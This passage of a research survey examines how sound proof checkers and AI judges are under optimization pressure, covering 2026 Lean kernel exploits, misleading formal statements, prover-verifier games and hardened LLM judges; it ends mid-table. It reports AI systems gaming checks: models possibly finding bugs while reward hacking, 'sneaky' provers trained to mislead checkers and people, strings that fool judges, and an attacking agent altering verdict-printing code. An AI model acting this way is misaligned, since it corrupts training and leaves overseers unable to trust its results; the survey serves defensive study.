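The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug in Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that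 the team had a fix within an hour. The patched version, 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary definition for such a type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary definition omitted it, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An attacker could put an ill-formed expression there and derive a contradiction from it. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

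Lean's ordinary front end checks that parameter, so an attacker needs custom code that sends the definition straight to the kernel. A sample of a million honest proofs would almost certainly have contained no such definition. But the ill-formed definition survived the export to text, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even against Comparator. Kumar meant it as a demonstration. According to *A wager*, he used it to help launch a company whose proof checker, Candle, has been proved correct.

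The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. On 22 July, version 4.32.1 had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that an attack required running code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe. On 21 August, version 4.33.1 fixed several more bugs. OpenAI's internal models had found one of them, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two different exploits. The internal models had also written an exploit for another.

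The first of these kernel mistakes was small. The kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal, and if a equalled b and b equalled c, it concluded that a equalled c. This inference is valid, but the kernel's equality test sometimes misses expressions that are equal, so the kernel could reject an equality and then accept it after checking two others. A definition built to exploit this change made the kernel accept two mismatched parts, which led to a contradiction.

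When such a bug comes to light, anyone who has stored formal proofs can check them again, which takes less effort than rechecking most other work, such as answers rated by people. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes 672 AI-written proofs that Lean 4.27.0 had accepted. All 672 passed again after the benchmark moved to version 4.33.1.

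Even a kernel without bugs can accept proofs of false statements if the logic it implements is unsound. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that for some statements, such as the claim that a program never reaches a forbidden state, a fairly weak assumption guarantees that whatever the logic proves is true. The assumption is that the logic is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradictions. If Lean proved such a claim and the claim were false, the program would reach the forbidden state after some number of steps, and one could prove this by running it. Lean's logic would then contain proofs of both the claim and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent. For more complicated kinds of statement, consistency alone isn't enough to guarantee truth.

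### What a second kernel adds

These bugs are mistakes in one program, so a second program written by other people may not share them. The main alternative, nanoda, is a kernel written by Chris Bailey in a different programming language. The table, based on de Moura's postmortem and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), shows how nanoda handled four of the bugs.

| Bug in the official kernel | Fixed in | Did nanoda accept the exploit? |
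|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | A week-old version did; the current one didn't |
| Changing answers about equality | 4.33.1 | No |
| Ill-formed statements treated as data | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Memory error on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | 4.33.1 | No |

Checking each proof with a second kernel helps because an invalid proof must then fool both kernels. But a producer that knows a bug in each kernel can build one proof that exploits both bugs, and that proof passes every time.

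Kumar's proof exploited separate bugs in Lean's official kernel and an older version of nanoda. That version of nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but it lacked an unrelated check on a name. The proof put an expression that exploited nanoda's bug where the official kernel wouldn't check it. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as a defence, as long as users keep all of them up to date.

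Kernels written by different people can also share a mistake. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its author had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Such overlap occurs partly because Lean has no complete mathematical description of its rules. As *A wager* puts it, the rules are whatever the kernel accepts, so anyone writing a new kernel has to consult the old one.

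The lean4lean project aims to remove this problem by writing down the rules and proving that its kernel follows them. The work is incomplete, and the missing parts include the nested definitions behind the Collatz bug. Still, its author, Mario Carneiro, found a soundness bug in the official kernel in 2025 while developing lean4lean. A finished proof would still depend on the checker that verified it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so some assumption will always remain.

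### Statements that say something else

Even with perfect kernels, software and axioms, Lean guarantees only that the formal statement is true. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny made six small misleading files that all build in Lean 4.34.1. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other appears to prove that 1 is prime. In the table, "second kernel" means nanoda, set to allow only the standard axioms.

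| Trick | List of axioms | Replay through Lean's kernel | Second kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Shows it | Accepts | Rejects |
| Leaving a placeholder for the proof | Shows it | Accepts | Rejects |
| Switching off the kernel's check | Looks normal | Rejects | Rejects |
| Using a number system with only one number | Looks normal | Accepts | Accepts |
| Redefining the plus sign | Looks normal | Accepts | Accepts |
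| Leaving a condition out of the definition of "prime" | Looks normal | Accepts | Accepts |

Only a reader of the statement and its definitions can catch the last three. Comparator would stop a producer from redefining the plus sign, because the definition would no longer match the one in the challenge file. It can't detect errors in the challenge file itself.

Such mistakes happen often without any attacker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five widely used collections of formal problems. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases produced a machine-checked proof of the defect, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Lean has to give every calculation a result, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and 2/0 as 0. A statement written without allowing for this may mean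 something quite different from the textbook version.

The tools ran on 13 released versions of the five collections, including seven of miniF2F, so the same defect can be counted several times. Many warnings are also false alarms. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, one of the collections, it dismissed 35% of them. Of the proven defects, 199 are axioms or placeholders in ProverBench alone. Neither figure is therefore a count of faulty problems.

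Only some defects in formal statements help a hostile producer. If a statement is false by mistake, it has no proof, so the checker rejects every attempt. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 statements that such defects had made unprovable, and the provers solved none. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. These defects lower a prover's score, whereas the dangerous ones make a problem easier, for example by leaving out part of the question or adding an assumption that nothing can satisfy. One problem in CombiBench described the smallest period of a sequence in a self-contradictory way, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

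Search tends to find the dangerous defects even when no one is trying to cheat. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended, a mistake nobody had noticed until then. Suppose someone formalizes 1,000 open problems and gets 980 right. If a prover solves 1% of the correct statements and half of the 20 faulty ones, which are much easier, it solves about ten of each. About half of its accepted proofs then solve the wrong problem, although 98% of the statements are correct.

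Language models can help find mismatches between informal claims and their formal statements, but not reliably. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected for this purpose, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. LeanTrail, a tool that matches the claims in a mathematical paper to formal statements, has a similar problem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) reports that, in tests on 98 items from three projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated some partly formalized claims as more complete than they were, while GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful ones as partial. The paper advises having a person confirm any claim that LeanTrail marks as fully formalized. At this step, even formal proof checking depends on the same kind of informal judgment as grading written proofs.

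However, a formal statement leaves much less to judge than a proof does. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in one sentence, so a mathematician can compare the formal statement with the intended one without reading the proof. The statement can also be finished before the producer starts work. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes top-level statements with as little AI assistance as possible, so that any mistakes are hopefully random and not introduced by a model to make its task easier. A determined search may still find these mistakes.

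This works best for well-known theorems. In a discussion started by Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow pointed out that it is much harder to confirm that Lean has checked a minor lemma in a new paper. Many people have examined the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, but perhaps only one referee will examine the lemma.

Proofs about software have another gap, because the statement being proved describes a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. The LessWrong post mentions Rowhammer, an attack that makes a memory chip behave in ways such a model usually leaves out. A proof that a program is secure can therefore be correct for the model while the actual computer is still vulnerable.

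### Are the faults repairable?

The LessWrong post argues that proof assistants are not ready to judge the output of AI systems that are rewarded for cheating. It cites mismatched statements, unwelcome axioms and deliberate back doors. One back door, in the proof assistant ACL2, lets users run arbitrary code at their own risk, and the post uses it to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The post also counts 83 reports of provable contradictions, nine of them still open, in the bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

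A commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and that proof assistants were still much closer to robust than any other system. The commenter also knew of no holes in the kernel, which now looks too optimistic, but the rest of the reply has held up fairly well. Lean's developers fixed most of the faults described here within hours or days, and a later comment on the same post noted that Lean had gained a checker designed for hostile proofs.

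The reply is most convincing for the kernel, the surrounding software and the axioms. Whether a proof follows the rules is an exact question, so a developer who finds a false acceptance can identify the mistake, fix it and add a test for it. A rater's preference for confident answers has no comparable fix. The reply is much less convincing for statements, because no program can define what a person meant.

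It is uncertain how quickly the repairs will get ahead of the attackers. *A wager* records a $256 bet its two authors made in September 2026 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof would pass Comparator, attract attention from at least two experienced Lean users, and take at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Both expect more kernel bugs. Max, who bets that it will happen, argues that training on Lean's verdicts will produce models that cheat, and that bugs can be almost arbitrarily well hidden. He adds that OpenAI's models may have found some of the summer's bugs while reward hacking, since it is unclear whether anyone was deliberately looking for them.

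Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, bets against it. An exported proof is plain text that can't run code, so experts can examine it from many angles without risk. For example, the ill-formed definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary source code. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since a language model could easily write 100 million lines.

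Thomas would win the bet if experts exposed every such proof within two days. That would be soon enough for a published theorem, but not for a training run, which rewards each proof as soon as the checker accepts it. After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) warned in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker that rewards it. By the time anyone discovers the flaw, training may have rewarded the model thousands of times for exploiting it.

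## Training producers to prove and checkers to resist

Because repairs to a checker can come too late for a training run, researchers have tried two ways to build the stricter standard into training. One keeps a provably sound checker fixed and trains only the producer, which has to learn to prove its answers. The other also trains the checker, against a producer trained to fool it. Researchers can use this second method even when nobody knows how to write a provably sound checker.

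### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then proves to a fixed verifier, through an interactive proof, that the answer is correct. The verifier's soundness holds for every question, answer and prover, but the model's success is measured only on average. Its "verifiability" is the probability that it gets the verifier to accept its answer to a question drawn from a fixed distribution. A user whose answer fails the check can ask again or find a better model.

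Their test case is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the GCD of 212 and 159, with the coefficients 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

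A false claim fails whatever coefficients come with it, so the soundness error is exactly 0. A claim of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A claim of 106 can pass the first check, since 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but it fails because 106 doesn't divide 159. A claim of 1 fails even though 1 divides both numbers, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients give 1.

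Amit and colleagues trained a small language model (6.3 million parameters) from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The second method needs no answer key, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so the researchers used transcript learning first.

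A third method adds intermediate steps to the transcripts. For 46 and 39, the GCD is 1 and the coefficients are −11 and 13, which are hard to guess. The Euclidean algorithm finds them by repeated division, with remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1. The annotated transcripts show the first few of these steps before the final coefficients. The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers the verifier accepted |
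|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning run took over a month on one graphics processor, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the verifiability at which the longer run started. The models trained with intermediate steps also proved some answers that they couldn't have proved by only copying the steps, because the algorithm needs more steps for those pairs than the transcripts showed.

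These figures clearly show the difference between average accuracy and soundness. After plain transcript learning, the verifier accepted 60.3% of answers, all of them correct, and rejected the 1.2% that were wrong. It also rejected the other 38.5%, which were correct answers with faulty proofs. Its average accuracy on this producer was therefore only 61.5%, even though its soundness error was 0. With the annotated model, the same verifier's average accuracy was 97.4%. Training the producer better reduced the false negatives, and the verifier never had any false positives that training could exploit.

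Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as a later implementation of their reinforcement learning method, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Unlike the verifier in their method, most RLVR checkers have no soundness theorem. When a verifier has one, the share of correct answers is at least the acceptance rate minus the soundness error.

The method requires a separate hand-written verifier for each task and, with current training methods, a separate model. Transcript learning also needs a supply of accepted proofs, which are easy to generate for the GCD but not for problems whose proofs are hard to find. One solution is to work backwards. For example, a proof that p is prime may require the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large, so one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. But a model trained this way may learn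 patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill. Amit and colleagues proved that transcript learning eventually produces a self-proving model, but their proof relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

### Larger models as provers

Much larger models can now take part in more complicated proofs. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 100 tasks, each with a fixed verifier whose soundness error is at most 1/2^23, or about one in eight million. Of these tasks, 36 need a single certificate, 40 need several rounds of interaction, and 24 use existing formal proof tools such as Lean. The models worked as agents that could write and run code.

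GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 of the 100 tasks on average over three runs, including 21 of the 40 multi-round tasks. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41, including 9 multi-round tasks. Both models sometimes chose a method that could prove a claim but failed to carry it out. On the multi-round tasks, Sol chose the right method in eight of its failures, and 44% of its failed runs contained errors in following the protocol or managing tools and time.

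Every claim in the benchmark is true, so these scores measure whether models can produce acceptable proofs. The low soundness error follows from the mathematics, not from the experiment. The scores also depend on task selection, because Shu and colleagues kept a task only if Sol could finish it within ten minutes when given a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed it. As with the GCD, a strict verifier leaves some correct claims unproved.

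### Games with a learned checker

For many tasks, nobody can write a provably sound verifier, but a neural network might learn to check answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training such a checker together with a prover. The prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and the checker then answers the question. The checker is trained to answer correctly, while the prover is trained to get a "yes" whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

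The game works when the checker commits to a strategy first, before seeing the question, and the prover then finds its best reply. If the checker sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, the checker can learn to use whatever the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues proved that the checker-first game is at equilibrium exactly when the checker is sound and the prover can convince it of every true "yes".

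The theorem assumes that a sound and complete checker is among the available strategies. It shows that the game would select such a checker, but not that a given neural network could be sound and complete. In practice, Anil and colleagues updated the two players in alternation. This is easier than computing the prover's best reply each time, but it can settle into bad equilibria, such as one where the checker ignores the prover.

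Anil and colleagues tested the game on images of 100 red and blue squares, each containing a small plus sign whose colour the checker had to identify. The checker could look at only part of the image, and the prover's messages specified where. After training, they froze the checker and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The checker's "yes" answers were right 100% of the time under the first attack and 99% under the second. When a checker had trained with a fully cooperative prover, its "yes" answers were never right under either attack. Such a checker can look excellent before the attacks, because a cooperative prover doesn't send it misleading messages.

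### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One large model, the prover, played two roles depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it had to write a correct solution that convinced a smaller model, the checker. In the sneaky role, it had to convince the checker of a solution with a wrong answer.

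Let v(x, z) be the checker's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to problem x, and let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write h for the helpful solution and s for the sneaky one. Averaged over problems, the rewards are

checker: −½·ℓ(v(x, h), c(x, h)) − ½·ℓ(v(x, s), c(x, s))

prover: ½·r(v(x, h), c(x, h)) + ½·r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s)).

Here ℓ is a penalty for misjudging a solution. The function r rewards any solution that fits its role more than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it gives the more convincing ones a higher reward.

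Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar equilibrium theorem for this game. If the checker accepted a wrong solution, a sneaky prover playing its best reply would find and use it, so the checker would do better by rejecting it. The argument holds only if the prover can produce every possible solution and always finds its best reply. They acknowledge that real language models can represent only some strategies and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

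The reward that worked best in training didn't even satisfy the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues compared a "gated" reward, which pays the checker's score if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise, with a "relative" one. The relative reward subtracts the average score for the group of solutions, reverses the sign if the solution doesn't fit the role, and gives −1 to any solution that scores no better than average. The table shows both rewards for a sneaky prover when the group's average score is 1. (The trained checkers' scores could exceed 1.)

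| Sneaky solution | Checker's score | Gated reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Correct, convincing | 1.8 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

Under the relative reward, a convincing solution that doesn't fit the prover's role earns more than an unconvincing one that does, which keeps the sneaky prover close to the style of good solutions. Under the gated reward, the checkers didn't consistently become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the checker could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

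In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a fresh checker on solutions from all earlier provers, half correct and half wrong, and then trained the prover against that checker. To test the checkers, they trained separate sneaky provers on three rewards and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. Later checkers generally took longer to exploit. Those with about a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps after the initial round, while those with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. But checkers as large as the prover didn't become more robust under the relative reward, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

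### Effects on human readers

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a model only to get right answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

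The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. This second result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, training against a small checker also produces a model that is better at misleading people, and developers would have to keep it from acting as the sneaky prover.

The helpful prover's solutions were more readable, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other model.

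Kim and Lee's remedy is to separate finding the answer from explaining it. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a small checker without changing the answer. They gave a sneaky translator the right answer so that it could avoid it and argue for a wrong one. The solver was right on 57.0% of new problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached only 22.3%.

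In this experiment, the separation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but that was nearly guaranteed once the translator learned to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether people find the translations easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better organized, and that in the second of two rounds the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The 22.3% figure may also exaggerate the ordinary game's loss of accuracy, because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator started from a finished solution.

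### Hardening a judge with its own failures

Developers can also train an existing language-model judge on outputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment called AdvJudge-Zero, which searched a judge's own output distribution for short strings that make it accept wrong answers. These strings fooled judges more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That rate is an upper bound, and more realistic strings worked less often.

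The experimenters then fine-tuned one judge to reject wrong answers that contained the strings they had found, and trained a model against it with GRPO. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement in the average came from avoiding a few very bad runs. The original judge caused eight collapses across two datasets, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all of them.

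But when the experimenters repeated the search against hardened judges, they found new strings that worked on 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The model in training hadn't found such strings often enough to cause a collapse, so the hardened judge was good enough for that model and amount of training. A stronger model might find the remaining strings, and the experimenters tested only one pair of model and judge in training.

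Another defence that Gupta and Joshi describe trains a judge on truncated answers labelled as wrong. This reduced the rate at which the judge accepted a known set of empty phrases to 0.1%, but the test used fixed outputs, with no model training against the judge. Of the studies in their survey, only seven tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

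*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates a similar cycle for the graders of agent tasks. Its method first copies only the agent's expected output into a new sandbox, so that the agent can't tamper with the grader, and then alternates between searching for exploits and repairing the grader. The repairs lowered the success rate of even those attackers that had hints or knew how the grader worked, while largely preserving the success of honest agents.

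### Survived attacks and proved bounds

If 300 independent attempts by one attacker all fail, that attacker's success rate is probably below 1%. But a different attacker may do much better, so no number of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the soundness error. Anil and colleagues concede that their checker may accept some wrong proofs that are hard to find. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a checker against every sneaky prover in the model family.

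Failed attacks provide evidence about how much training it takes to fool a checker. Developers benefit from knowing that an attacker needed ten times as many training steps to fool the newest checker, especially if the real training run will be shorter than the attack. This evidence weakens when the producer gets stronger or finds a kind of attack nobody tried.

Cryptography also relies partly on a record of failed attacks, since the computational soundness described earlier depends on nobody finding two tables with the same fingerprint. But cryptographers have spent decades publicly attacking a small number of fixed functions, and a proof shows that cheating the verifier would require breaking one of them. A hardened judge is a new neural network with no such proof. Its developers can't list all the ways it might fail, and retraining it to fix one failure may introduce others.

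A proved bound has a different weakness. It applies to a mathematical description of the verifier, and the program that runs may not match that description. Suppose someone writes the GCD verifier with 32-bit integers in a language where oversized results wrap around. A prover claims that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1 and sends the coefficients −1,944,890,851 and 1,944,890,851. The true sum is −103,079,215,103, but the program computes it as 1. Since 1 divides both numbers, the program accepts the false claim. Honest proofs wouldn't reveal the bug, because numbers up to 10,000 never need such large coefficients. Someone comparing the code with the proof could find it, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Using larger integers or limiting the coefficients would fix it.

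The two approaches also protect users at different times. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that prover-verifier games have mostly served as a training device, while a verifier checks every answer a self-proving model gives. If a self-proving model gets worse after an update, or someone replaces it with a dishonest one, the verifier rejects more answers but still accepts hardly any wrong ones. Someone who reads a helpful prover's solution without running a checker has to trust that training worked and that the model is still in its helpful role.

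The main restriction on using proved bounds is that someone has to define the intended criterion exactly. The definition of the GCD takes one line, but no comparable definition exists for good medical advice. Even the protocols of Chen and colleagues, which allow for human judgment, need an exact description of how the judgments combine.

Learned checkers don't need a definition, but in these experiments they needed an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues used known answers to train the checker and to decide whether each solution fitted its role, as did Kim and Lee. For work without an answer key, a developer would have to train the checker on problems with known answers and hope that its resistance carries over. Kirchner and colleagues think that training on diverse subjects might achieve this, but they used only one dataset, of school mathematics problems, and didn't test this idea.

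## How the order of domains changes under the stricter standard

AI researchers often sort tasks by how easy the results are to check, because this seems to predict which tasks AI will master first. The best-known version of this idea is the "verifier's law" in Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Sudoku is at the easy end, since checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Tasks like writing an essay or proposing a new diet are at the hard end, because checking the essay's facts or the diet's benefits may take longer than coming up with either. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, for example, can make a task easier to check.

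Wei lists five properties of a verifiable task: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and it can rank solutions by quality. Only the noise property concerns the checker's errors, and Wei defines low noise as a tight correlation between the check's result and the solution's quality. Like average accuracy, this correlation depends on which solutions are included, and Wei doesn't consider solutions optimized to pass. One example in the essay is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but any layperson can check quickly. This check works if the builders were trying to make a good site, but builders who only wanted to pass it could build only the pages a layperson is likely to open.

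The omission matters because the law is about training, and training optimizes solutions to pass the check. Training on a check reliably improves real quality only if a higher score never goes with lower quality. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful scores rarely meet this condition.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy instead judges tasks by how well an AI system can practise them, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. He expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle, and slower progress in creative and strategic work. His list of verifiable tasks also includes maximizing the time people spend watching videos. A computer can record that time exactly, but watch time is a poor measure of whether the videos were worth watching. His ranking therefore reflects whether an automatic score V exists,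 and gives little information about how closely V matches V*.

A month later, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* called the reward functions in RLVR "objective (non-gameable)". In an earlier comment quoted by Willison, however, he wrote that a language model quickly learns to game learned reward models. Gupta and Joshi cite two other claims that programmed checks can't be gamed: a survey's statement that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a description of exact answer matching as unhackable.

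Later writers have refined the rankings. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, counts web search as easy to verify, along with coding and mathematics, because a reader can click a link to see whether it is real. However, a click shows only that the page exists, and a producer could learn to cite real pages that don't support its claims. Keles points out that two people would not write the same tests for one system, so even a mechanical verdict depends on the choices of whoever wrote the tests. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, separates problems that anyone can check from problems that need an answer key the solver doesn't have. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models are good at.

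*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, does not assume that outputs are produced honestly. It grades checks by scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and argues that a sufficiently capable model will eventually game any fixed reward. This is plausible for code, but some other kinds of computation have fixed checkers that no producer can fool.

### Computations that carry a certificate

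A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, such as the factors of a number. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with one multiplication, and no producer can get a wrong factorization, such as 87 × 99, past that check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that some solutions take a split second to verify but are practically impossible to find, and that internet security depends on this. The check would stay sound even if factoring became easy, because a producer that discovered a fast way to factor large numbers would only get more correct answers accepted.

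Certifying that something doesn't exist is harder. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Any values it finds serve as the certificate, but if it reports that none exist, there is nothing to inspect. Engineers rely on such reports to conclude, for example, that a protocol has no attack of a certain kind, but the reports can be wrong. *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2017) describes a 2016 competition for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and other theories. The solvers contradicted each other 603 times because three of them gave incorrect results.

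Many solvers therefore write a proof when they find no solution. Take a formula with four conditions, called clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A proof that no values satisfy all four clauses needs only two steps. The first step derives clause 5, that x is true, because if x were false, clause 1 would make y true and clause 2 would fail. The second step derives a contradiction, because clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the LRAT format, in which each step lists the clauses it uses, in order, so the checker only has to follow the list. Any solution to the original clauses would also satisfy every clause that follows from them, so a valid sequence of such steps can't end in a contradiction if a solution exists. The soundness error is therefore 0 for every producer.

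One of these proofs, which settled a problem about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5), takes up 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) presents a program that checked the proof in reasonable time and comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

Without such a proof, even a simple checker can be unsound. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write checkers and prove them sound, then compared these checkers with existing ones. Three existing checkers accepted invalid proofs that satisfiable formulas had no solution. One, lrat-check, accepted a final step that cited no clauses. Another, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it took 010 to mean 8 instead of 10. Given a formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, it found a contradiction where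 there was none. Solvers would not normally write 10 as 010, so a large sample of ordinary proofs would probably never have exposed the mistake.

The verified LRAT checkers accepted all 206 proofs in a test set produced with real solvers and none of about 3,200 bad proofs. They also withstood five deliberate attacks. The faster of the two matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker on a single processor thread.

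Other parts of the system were less secure. One attacking agent changed the code that prints the verdict, so that a hidden setting made the program print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. The soundness theorem didn't cover that code. Philipp fixed this by rejecting any change to the files that print verdicts.

A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. SMT solvers let users add an assumption and later withdraw it. A solver called Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it sometimes reported that a problem had no solution because of an assumption the user had withdrawn. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the formula Sundance had written. The checker can avoid this error by reading the user's original problem directly. Firsov and Livshits, in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, likewise argue for verifying the verifiers of zero-knowledge proofs, which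 can show that a claim is true without revealing why.

### Seven kinds of checking compared

The table lists certificates with the kinds of checking covered earlier. The last column gives each kind's rank by errors on ordinary outputs, then its rank under the stricter standard. A rank is "measured" if researchers have tested that kind of checker both on ordinary outputs and under attack or training, and "inferred" if part of that evidence is missing. Even the measured ranks are based on different tasks, so kinds ranked close together could swap places.

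| What is checked | Error on ordinary outputs | Error found under optimization | Proved bound | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computations with a certificate | None in 206 solver proofs | None in verified checkers; three unverified ones accepted false proofs | Soundness error 0, if the parser, compiler and output code are correct | 1= → 1, measured |
| Formal proofs in Lean, for the claim as formally stated | None found on rechecking 672 AI-written proofs | Several bogus proofs passed in 2026; developers fixed the known bugs | None for Lean's kernel | 1= → 2, measured |
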